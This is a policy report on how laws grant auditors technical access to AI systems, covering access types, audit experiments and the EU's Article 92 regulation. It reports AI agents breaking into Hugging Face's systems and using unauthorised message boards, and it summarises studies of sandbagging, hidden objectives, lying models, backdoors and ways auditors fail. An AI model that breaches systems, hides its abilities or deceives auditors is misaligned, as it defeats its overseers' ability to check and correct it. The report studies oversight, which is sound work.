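# How Laws Specify Technical Access for Audits of AI Systems

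## Audits of AI systems and the legal right of access

In an audit of an AI system, a qualified outsider systematically examines the system, or the company that builds or runs it, gathers evidence, and reports whether the company's claims are accurate and whether it meets applicable standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition. It divides the work into verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it.

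In this report, an auditor is any person or body that audits AI systems, including firms and nonprofits that call themselves evaluators. Auditors' findings are limited by their access. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot will not learn which data the company trained it on, or whether an internal test found a fault before launch. A law that requires audits therefore has to specify what the auditor may see or delegate that decision. An access requirement is a binding rule that makes a company give an auditor or regulator access to parts of its AI system or information about it.

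### Who audits, and what they check

Auditors differ widely in their legal standing with the companies they audit. A regulator acts under powers granted by law and may appoint an outside expert when its own staff lack the technical skills. A private auditor usually works under a contract with the company, which chooses and pays the auditor. An independent researcher, such as one at a university or newspaper, often has no agreement with the company and works with whatever is available to the public.

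Access to an AI system tends to depend on who is examining it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes what each group typically gets. A company's own teams have full access, trusted third parties have partial access, and regulators have either full or partial access. Outside researchers and ordinary users see only the product's outputs, though they sometimes notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

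Testing a model and checking a company's compliance require different kinds of access. Testers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, so they must be able to run it. Auditors checking compliance compare what the company did with what a law, or its own published safety policy, required. They check, for example, whether it ran the promised tests before release, who signed off, and whether it reported a serious incident in time. For this they need documents, records and interviews, and they may never query the model. A model can also do well in every test even though its developer protects it poorly against theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole organisations, including the models that a company uses only internally.

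Both kinds of audit need a standard to measure against as well as access. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, and argued that it disproportionately mislabelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that COMPAS satisfied a different definition of fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show how analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data when nobody has set the standard.

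### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot includes more than its main model. When someone asks it to summarise a contract, the company's software combines the request with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user usually does not see. A *safety filter*, often a separate and smaller model, may check the request and block it. The main model then turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The *model weights*, numbers set by training, determine how that calculation runs, and the intermediate results at each layer are the *internal activations*. The model produces a list of *output probabilities*, one for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks a word or piece from the list, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

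Many recent models work through a task in *written reasoning* before they answer, and the company may hide or shorten this text before the user sees it. The model may also use *tools*, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *Logs* record the inputs, the outputs and what the tools did. The company usually keeps the *training data*, which was used to set the model's weights, private.

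An auditor who tests only the finished product cannot easily tell which part of the system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter that the company could later switch off.

### Four kinds of access

**Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its inner workings. For example, an auditor could test a model that screens job applications by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the decisions.

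**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as output probabilities. The screening model might reject both applications in a pair, yet give "invite" a probability of 40 per cent under one name and 5 per cent under the other. An auditor who saw only the decisions would miss that gap.

**White-box access** is full access to a model's weights and internal activations, usually with the ability to modify or retrain the model. An auditor could look for a pattern in the activations that correlates with applicants' ethnicity, suppress it, and see whether the decisions change.

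**Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model: training data, documents, internal test results and staff. With this access, the auditor might find an internal memo showing that the company knew of the gap before it sold the product.

The boundaries between these types of access are less clear than their names suggest. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides the range from black box to white box into steps, starting with the output alone, then adding the word probabilities, then the model's hidden layers one at a time, beginning with those nearest the output. It varies the number of queries and the auditor's computing power separately, since extensive access is of little use to an auditor who may ask only ten questions. The terms are also used inconsistently. Vadlamani and colleagues use "grey-box" for a third party reading a model's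 documentation under controlled conditions, which is outside-the-box access by the definitions above. A legislator who uses one of these terms without defining it leaves room for dispute about what the company must provide.

### When the company decides

When the law doesn't require access, the auditor has to negotiate it with the company. Developers who give auditors access to non-public material typically do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers can heavily influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

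In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them through cybersecurity exercises. Three outsiders investigated at OpenAI's offices: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), includes the terms of the investigation along with the findings.

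The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, which asked whether the exercise itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reported that METR had wanted this last topic to be central to such investigations. OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July. By the company's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

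The investigators had extensive outside-the-box access for the main model involved but no black-box access, meaning they could not query it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data and had to request it instead. OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts with the written reasoning intact. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

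On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, they received a broader set of 1,196 on the third visit. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts now covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The broader set also led them to correct earlier findings. For example, a term they had taken for a phase of a joint project was an agent's name.

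Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for computing power, using about $400,000 of free credits. There was too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the breach. They list this among the study's limitations and say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark it in the text, and that they stand by those conclusions. They also admit that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after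 the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had first offered, and they praise it for that. But under these terms, OpenAI could have stopped after two days and 285 transcripts, and the investigators could not have required more.

### Five questions for every access requirement

A law can replace bargaining over access with fixed terms. Its drafters have to decide who gets access, what triggers it, what the auditor may access, under what conditions, and what happens if the company refuses.

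Where no law grants a right of access, a company chooses who examines its AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, one that works inside the company. A legislature can instead give the right of access to a regulator or, as Illinois does in its audit law, to private auditors.

A law can require an audit on a fixed date, before a model is released, after an incident, or when a regulator suspects a violation. Narrow wording can exclude major events. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an evaluation, did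 not trigger this duty.

A technology-specific rule names the technical means by which an auditor may access an AI system, such as queries through an application programming interface (API), a defined channel through which one program sends requests to another. A functional rule requires whatever access is, for example, "reasonably necessary" for the audit and leaves the means open. A technology-specific rule is easier to enforce when it takes effect, but a functional rule is easier to apply to systems built after the law passes.

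Conditions of access cover time, place, confidentiality and publication, and voluntary terms vary widely. For its investigation of break-ins by Claude models, METR got an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees who were free to share confidential information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic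 also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

A company that refuses access under a voluntary scheme usually faces only bad publicity. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The same month, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised independent evaluation as part of an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the 31st. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A statute can impose a fine for refusal or let the regulator keep the product off the market until the company complies.

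### Where the answers can be written

Legislators seldom write all five answers into one text. The right of access and the penalty for refusing it belong in a statute, or in the EU, in a regulation or directive that the Parliament and the Council adopt. Such texts bind everyone they cover and take years to change, so they are poorly suited to specifying the details of an interface.

A legislature can leave the details of a law to an executive body. In the EU, the European Commission can adopt an implementing act, which sets uniform conditions for applying a law, or a delegated act, which supplements or amends its non-essential parts. The EU's detailed rules on access to general-purpose AI models are in an implementing regulation. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. In the US, agencies fill in the details of laws by issuing regulations.

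In an individual decision, a regulator orders a named developer to provide access to a named model through a specified channel by a specified date. The regulator can choose an access technique that suits the system, but the company learns the exact terms only when the order arrives.

Codes of practice and technical standards are less binding than laws. A code describes how companies can meet a legal duty. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign may have to prove by other means that it complies with the duty. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical standards, which can specify details as small as the format of a log file. Companies generally have to follow a standard only if a law or contract requires it.

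The level determines who makes the technical choice. If a statute grants "adequate" access and a regulator can issue decisions, an official chooses whether the auditor gets API queries or the weights. If nobody has that power, the company makes the first offer, and an auditor who finds it inadequate has to accept it or go to court.

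## What auditors can find with each kind of access

An official who can order either API queries or the weights needs to know what the weights would add. To find this out, some researchers list the techniques that each kind of access makes possible. Others plant a fault in a model, or measure one exactly, and then see which auditors find it.

### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than query access. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Auditors can find faults by querying a model, but they can't rule them out this way, however many queries they send.

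An auditor who has the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, because the auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. Developers train models not to output dangerous information, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo that training and reveal the information the model still contains.

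Casper and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to conservatives and liberals. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to the activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics. That is better evidence than a set of conversations without pandering, although the classifier may just be too weak.

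Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. If they know which tests the developer ran, they can run different ones, and if they have the training data, they can trace a bias to its source.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask instead what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model itself. The first three do not determine how the product behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce quite different models. Only the trained model shows how the system behaves, and the weakest form of access to it is the ability to query it, so Cen and Alur treat this black-box access as the minimum. It also has practical advantages, in their view, because queries expose little of the company's technology and the same test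 still works after the company changes the architecture.

The main claims of the two papers are compatible, although the papers sound opposed. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient. They say it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they concede Casper and colleagues' point that deeper access can be better at showing how to fix a fault. Casper and colleagues never suggest that auditors can do without queries. A law could satisfy both papers by guaranteeing queries in every audit and adding more access where the audit's purpose requires it.

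Researchers still disagree about how often auditors need deeper access. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline, because a regulator who wants to repeat an audit across many companies can't tailor it to each system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny.

Cen and Alur propose a statistical test for deciding when queries aren't enough. The auditor writes the legal requirement as a function *g* of the model *f*, so that the model complies when *g(f)* ≤ 0. If the law allows a hiring tool's selection rates to differ by at most η between two groups, then *g(f)* is the difference between the rates, minus η. The auditor then chooses a starting presumption and an acceptable rate of false alarms, and makes assumptions about, for example, who applies for the jobs. If queries can't produce enough evidence to overturn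 the presumption at that false-alarm rate, the auditor needs more access.

The choice of presumption also affects how much companies disclose. A company gains by disclosing as little as possible if the auditor presumes that its model complies, but has a reason to disclose more if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. New York City's law on hiring tools calls for "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying which presumption applies.

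The minimum access that Cen and Alur propose suits audits of how a system behaves, but is less suited to investigations of past events. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI could not query the main model, but still reconstructed much of what its agents had done. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) explain in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the evidence after an incident lies in logs, prompts and records of tool use, some of which disappear quickly. The provider may also have updated the model without telling anyone, in which case new queries test a different system. An investigator who has only inputs and outputs can reach only low-confidence conclusions about the cause.

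### How to measure what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues, one of whom is Cen, measured how much each kind of access improves an audit. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out, such as the gap between two groups' selection rates.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error of the estimates.
3. Build a stand-in for the auditor. This *probe* is a small neural network that takes in what an auditor would see and puts out a finding. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer.
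4. List the auditor's resources and pick several amounts of each. Here they are the level of access *ℓ*, the number of queries *n*, and computing power *p*, which the study measures as the number of adjustable values in the probe.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of the three.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, *P(ℓ, n, p)*.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that reach the same score.

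Each of these curves connects combinations of access and number of queries that produce equally good audits. If one curve passes through both "little access, many queries" and "more access, few queries", an auditor can use more queries to make up for less access, or the reverse. If a curve runs parallel to the query axis, more queries don't improve the audit.

The levels of access are those already described, from the answer alone to the hidden layers, and each level includes those below it. For a model that only answers yes or no, the numerical score behind the answer replaces the word probabilities. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points and data. Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because somebody might design a better probe.

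### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimates the gap between a model's average decisions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, on artificial data. They rewarded some for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gaps varied widely. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers and tested them on 253 others. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the probes had between 500 and 200,000 adjustable values.

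Full access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more adjustable values, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small benefit of access makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see by querying the model.

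Even an audit of 100 queries is very small. With 50 people in each group and selection rates near one half, an auditor who subtracts one group's rate from the other's gets a standard error of about 0.10. An auditor who can send thousands of queries would have even less use for access to the hidden layers.

### Manipulated answers

The second task tests whether an auditor can detect when a developer secretly returns the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor sent. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and tested the probes on about 240 that the probes had not seen. The number of queries per model ranged from 1 to 1,400.

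The measure here is the AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probes stayed at about 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries. The numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, for a total of about 0.69, which is far from reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

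Two years earlier, Cen had written with Alur that one advantage of black-box audits is that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, though they left protection against manipulation to future work. The later experiment undercuts that claim, because an auditor with only the answers could not tell whether they were real.

The figures also depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer picked a substitute query that the model answered with similar confidence. Without that precaution, the numerical score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. The researchers did not test a developer who also invents the hidden layers' values, though they expect that to be harder than flipping an answer.

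### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. There are about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts for each model. They trained the probes on 100 to 3,000 transcripts, then tested them on replies about statements that were not in the training data.

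Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC the most, by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The AUROC from the reply text alone also varied a lot between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, it was 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four models, using the largest probe.

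| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 1,800 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |

A probe trained on the reply text of 1,800 transcripts scores 0.850. If the company also provides the word probabilities, the probe scores about the same, 0.847, with only 560 transcripts. A company that prefers not to share the probabilities could therefore offer about three times as many queries instead. This would give the auditor more work, because the probe can learn only from transcripts labelled as honest or dishonest.

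Extra queries do not make up for a lack of access to the hidden layer in this way. Even 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer score only 0.904, compared with 0.924 for 100 transcripts with it. Mistral is an exception, because 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer score 0.883, about the same as 180 with one (0.884). On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer score 0.884, while 100 with one score 0.983. A legislator who used the Mistral result to decide how many transcripts can replace hidden-layer access would set the wrong terms for Qwen.

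The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With all the data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing in one test, where a user with harmful intentions asks a multiple-choice question and the model deliberately picks a wrong option. More transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie, and more access did the same for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies in their training data.

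The task also understates what an auditor can do with text alone. In one transcript, the model's output describes Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a traditional dish. Anyone with an encyclopaedia could catch that lie without access to the hidden layers. The probe cannot check facts this way because it receives only a compressed count of the words. The advantage of hidden layers in these figures therefore applies mainly to statements the auditor cannot check.

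### Searching for hidden behaviour

In all three of these tasks, the auditor knows what to look for, but a safety auditor often doesn't. Researchers study that situation with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to behave badly in some way and another team has to identify the behavior.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025, is an early example. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, and the team limited to an API did not. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

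Later games had less encouraging results for auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with outside partners. The auditors received several models and had to say which were sandbagging, meaning hiding their abilities during a test. They misjudged most of the models. When they read transcripts and tried different prompts, they accused honest models and missed dishonest ones. Probes on the activations were more informative but also raised false alarms.

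Retraining worked best. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be may only need to remove the sandbagging. In this game, permission to train the model therefore helped auditors more than access to its internals.

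In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them to deny the behaviour when asked. The auditor, an AI agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

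With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. White-box tools did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One of them, intended to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

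This doesn't overturn the result of Marks and colleagues, because none of the tools gave the agent the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often left tools unused, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence it had. A more capable auditor might find more with the same access.

The tools that worked best in *AuditBench* count as black-box, but auditors can't use them through a chat window alone. They have to be able to write the first words of the model's reply, or give the model raw text without the usual chat format. A law that grants "API access" without further detail could leave auditors unable to use these tools.

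### Information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also considers what the company tells the auditor and how long the auditor has, which the experiments mostly hold constant. Its taxonomy treats model access, model information and time as separate aspects, and divides information into four types, covering training data, deployment, internal tests and safety measures. The paper then combines the aspects into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. It offers these levels as an interpretation of the word "appropriate" in the EU's code of practice.

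| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; written reasoning; safety filters that the auditor can switch off | Topics in the training data; system prompt; statements about internal tests; list and performance of safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Settings in use; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
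| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor sets; full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think companies could already offer AL2.

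The levels come from published accounts of company practice, earlier literature and conversations with experts. Nobody has tested whether an auditor at AL2 finds more than one at AL1. The labels can also mislead. AL1 is labelled as giving "minimal" information, but it includes the design of the safety filters, which the taxonomy classes as "substantial". The taxonomy counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access or an interface that allows the same operations. A rule that lists the operations an auditor may carry out avoids this confusion.

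Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators get less time in practice than is recommended. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly reuse existing tests and find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer periods take up more of the company's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during a longer evaluation that the auditor is no longer testing the final product. Some later arrangements, such as METR's investigation of the Claude break-ins, have allowed more time.

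There is little experimental evidence on how the length of an audit affects what auditors find. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, but they also gained the right to train the models in between, so the effect of the extra hours can't be separated from the effect of the added access. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every investigation the same limit. Goyal and colleagues mention audit length only as something others could add to their method. The argument for 20 days is plausible, but none of these studies shows what an auditor with 20 days would find that one with five would miss.

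Charnock and colleagues also say that aspects of access don't appear to be substitutes for each other, which seems to contradict the trades that Goyal and colleagues found. But they acknowledge that deeper access can partly make up for a short audit, since word probabilities give equally precise results from fewer samples. The lie-detection figures show this trade, but it isn't possible in the manipulation task. Whether a company can offer more queries in place of deeper access therefore depends on what the audit is for.

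### From test models to frontier models

Goyal and colleagues used very small classifiers in their first two tasks. Each takes five numbers as input and has 865 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, while the largest language model in the third task has 72 billion. The fairness result probably carries over to larger models because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. It applies wherever the audit concerns a rate and the auditor can send many queries. Someone must still decide which queries are representative, which is harder for a chatbot than for a hiring tool.

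The manipulation result is less likely to carry over to chatbots in detail. An auditor can't tell from a yes or no answer whether the developer swapped the question, but usually can from a page of text. A dishonest chatbot developer would more likely substitute a safer model or add hidden instructions during the audit, and the experiment didn't cover either. The useful layers may also differ. In the classifiers, the layer nearest the input added information, while in most of the language models nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output.

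The studies of language models have a different weakness, because researchers planted the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch, or harder if it actively resisted. The main game run by Taylor and colleagues and most of the work by Sheshadri and colleagues also use a single base model, Llama 3.3, which is far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026.

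Direct evidence is scarce because frontier developers keep their weights private. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. To draw the curves in Goyal and colleagues' method, a researcher needs every level of access as well as the right answers, so only a frontier model's developer, or someone working with its full cooperation, could apply the method to that model.

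## The EU rule on access to general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act of June 2024 lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, to give it access to those models. One short article of the Act grants this power, and a Commission regulation of July 2026 adds the detail.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers, which the Act calls providers. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also address risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027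 to comply, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

### The power in Article 92

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model for two purposes. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the documents and answers it has gathered under Article 91 are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The condition about documents doesn't apply to these investigations, so the AI Office could begin one without sending any questions first. For either purpose, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

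The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is partly technology-specific, because it names APIs and source code, and partly functional, because it covers everything else with "appropriate". It does not mention model weights. Weights usually matter more than source code because the same training code can produce quite different models.

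A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for not providing access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Before it requests access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue can help officials learn which versions of a model exist and which tools the company's staff use. It resembles the negotiation before a voluntary audit, except that the AI Office can follow it with a binding decision.

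### From one phrase to a list

Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act with detailed arrangements for evaluations. The European Commission adopted this act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

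Article 2 of the regulation requires each decision requesting access to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. It doesn't set one level of access for every evaluation, so officials make the technical choice for each model.

The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, including for latency (the delay between a request and the reply) and throughput (the amount of work the system handles in a given time). Without such minimums, a provider could open an API on time but make it too slow for a serious evaluation.

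The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The regulation lists what it may include:

- APIs
- "internal access"
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" during interaction with the model

The list covers more than white-box access. For example, access to the hosting infrastructure could reveal whether the provider substituted another model during the evaluation. The list does not mention training data or internal test reports, but the AI Office can demand documents and other information under Article 91.

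The regulation doesn't define "internal access" or "system state". "System state" could mean a model's activations, or the files and memory that an AI agent uses during a task. This vagueness is less serious than it would be if the list were the whole rule, because each decision has to specify the access, and officials can name the exact operations they need. The recitals, which give the reasons for the regulation, mention legal certainty and proportionality but don't compare the forms of access.

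Providers must also ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A tight limit on queries could breach this rule, and so could software that automatically suspends evaluators who ask about hacking. The words "or other" extend the ban beyond technology, perhaps to contract terms that stop an evaluator from using the results. Minor inconveniences are allowed, because a constraint must impede the evaluation "materially".

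The provider must give access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation, without undue delay and within the time limit. A provider that needs longer can ask for an extension before the deadline, with reasons. A request for access also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine the provider for the conduct under investigation. Restarts can extend that period to at most ten years, not counting time spent in court.

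### Employees' access as a yardstick

The same article allows the Commission to request all the levels of access that the provider's own employees have. The clause drew objections as soon as the Commission published a draft of the regulation, Ares(2026)2709234, on 12 March 2026. In a submission that PPC Land quotes, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called the clause "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wrote that the clause went far beyond similar EU rules and would set a dangerous precedent.

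The standard is inconsistent because the Commission's access depends on what each company allows its own staff. If one company lets fifty researchers retrain its models and another allows retraining only through an automated system, the Commission gets different access under the same wording. A company could even reduce the access it must give the Commission by restricting its own staff.

However, the yardstick has two practical advantages. It keeps up with technology, because the rule covers a new tool for reading a model's internals once employees start using it. It also makes it harder for a provider to claim that a form of access is impossible when its own staff have it.

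In the draft, employee-level access was the last item in the list. The final text puts it in a separate sentence, which says access "may include but is not limited to" what employees have. Employee access is therefore neither a guaranteed minimum nor a maximum. The lack of a maximum could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, after which OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use the main model involved. If employee access were the maximum, the Commission could not ask to query that model. The final wording lets it ask, but whether it could make a company restore a deactivated model is untested.

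### The dispute over logs

The European Commission can also require a provider to disable logging that could track or record its access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Companies normally log how people use their models to run the service and to detect intruders.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, supported the clause. Writing for the institute, Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that without the clause, a provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them. For instance, a provider that can read the test questions could train the model on them before the next round.

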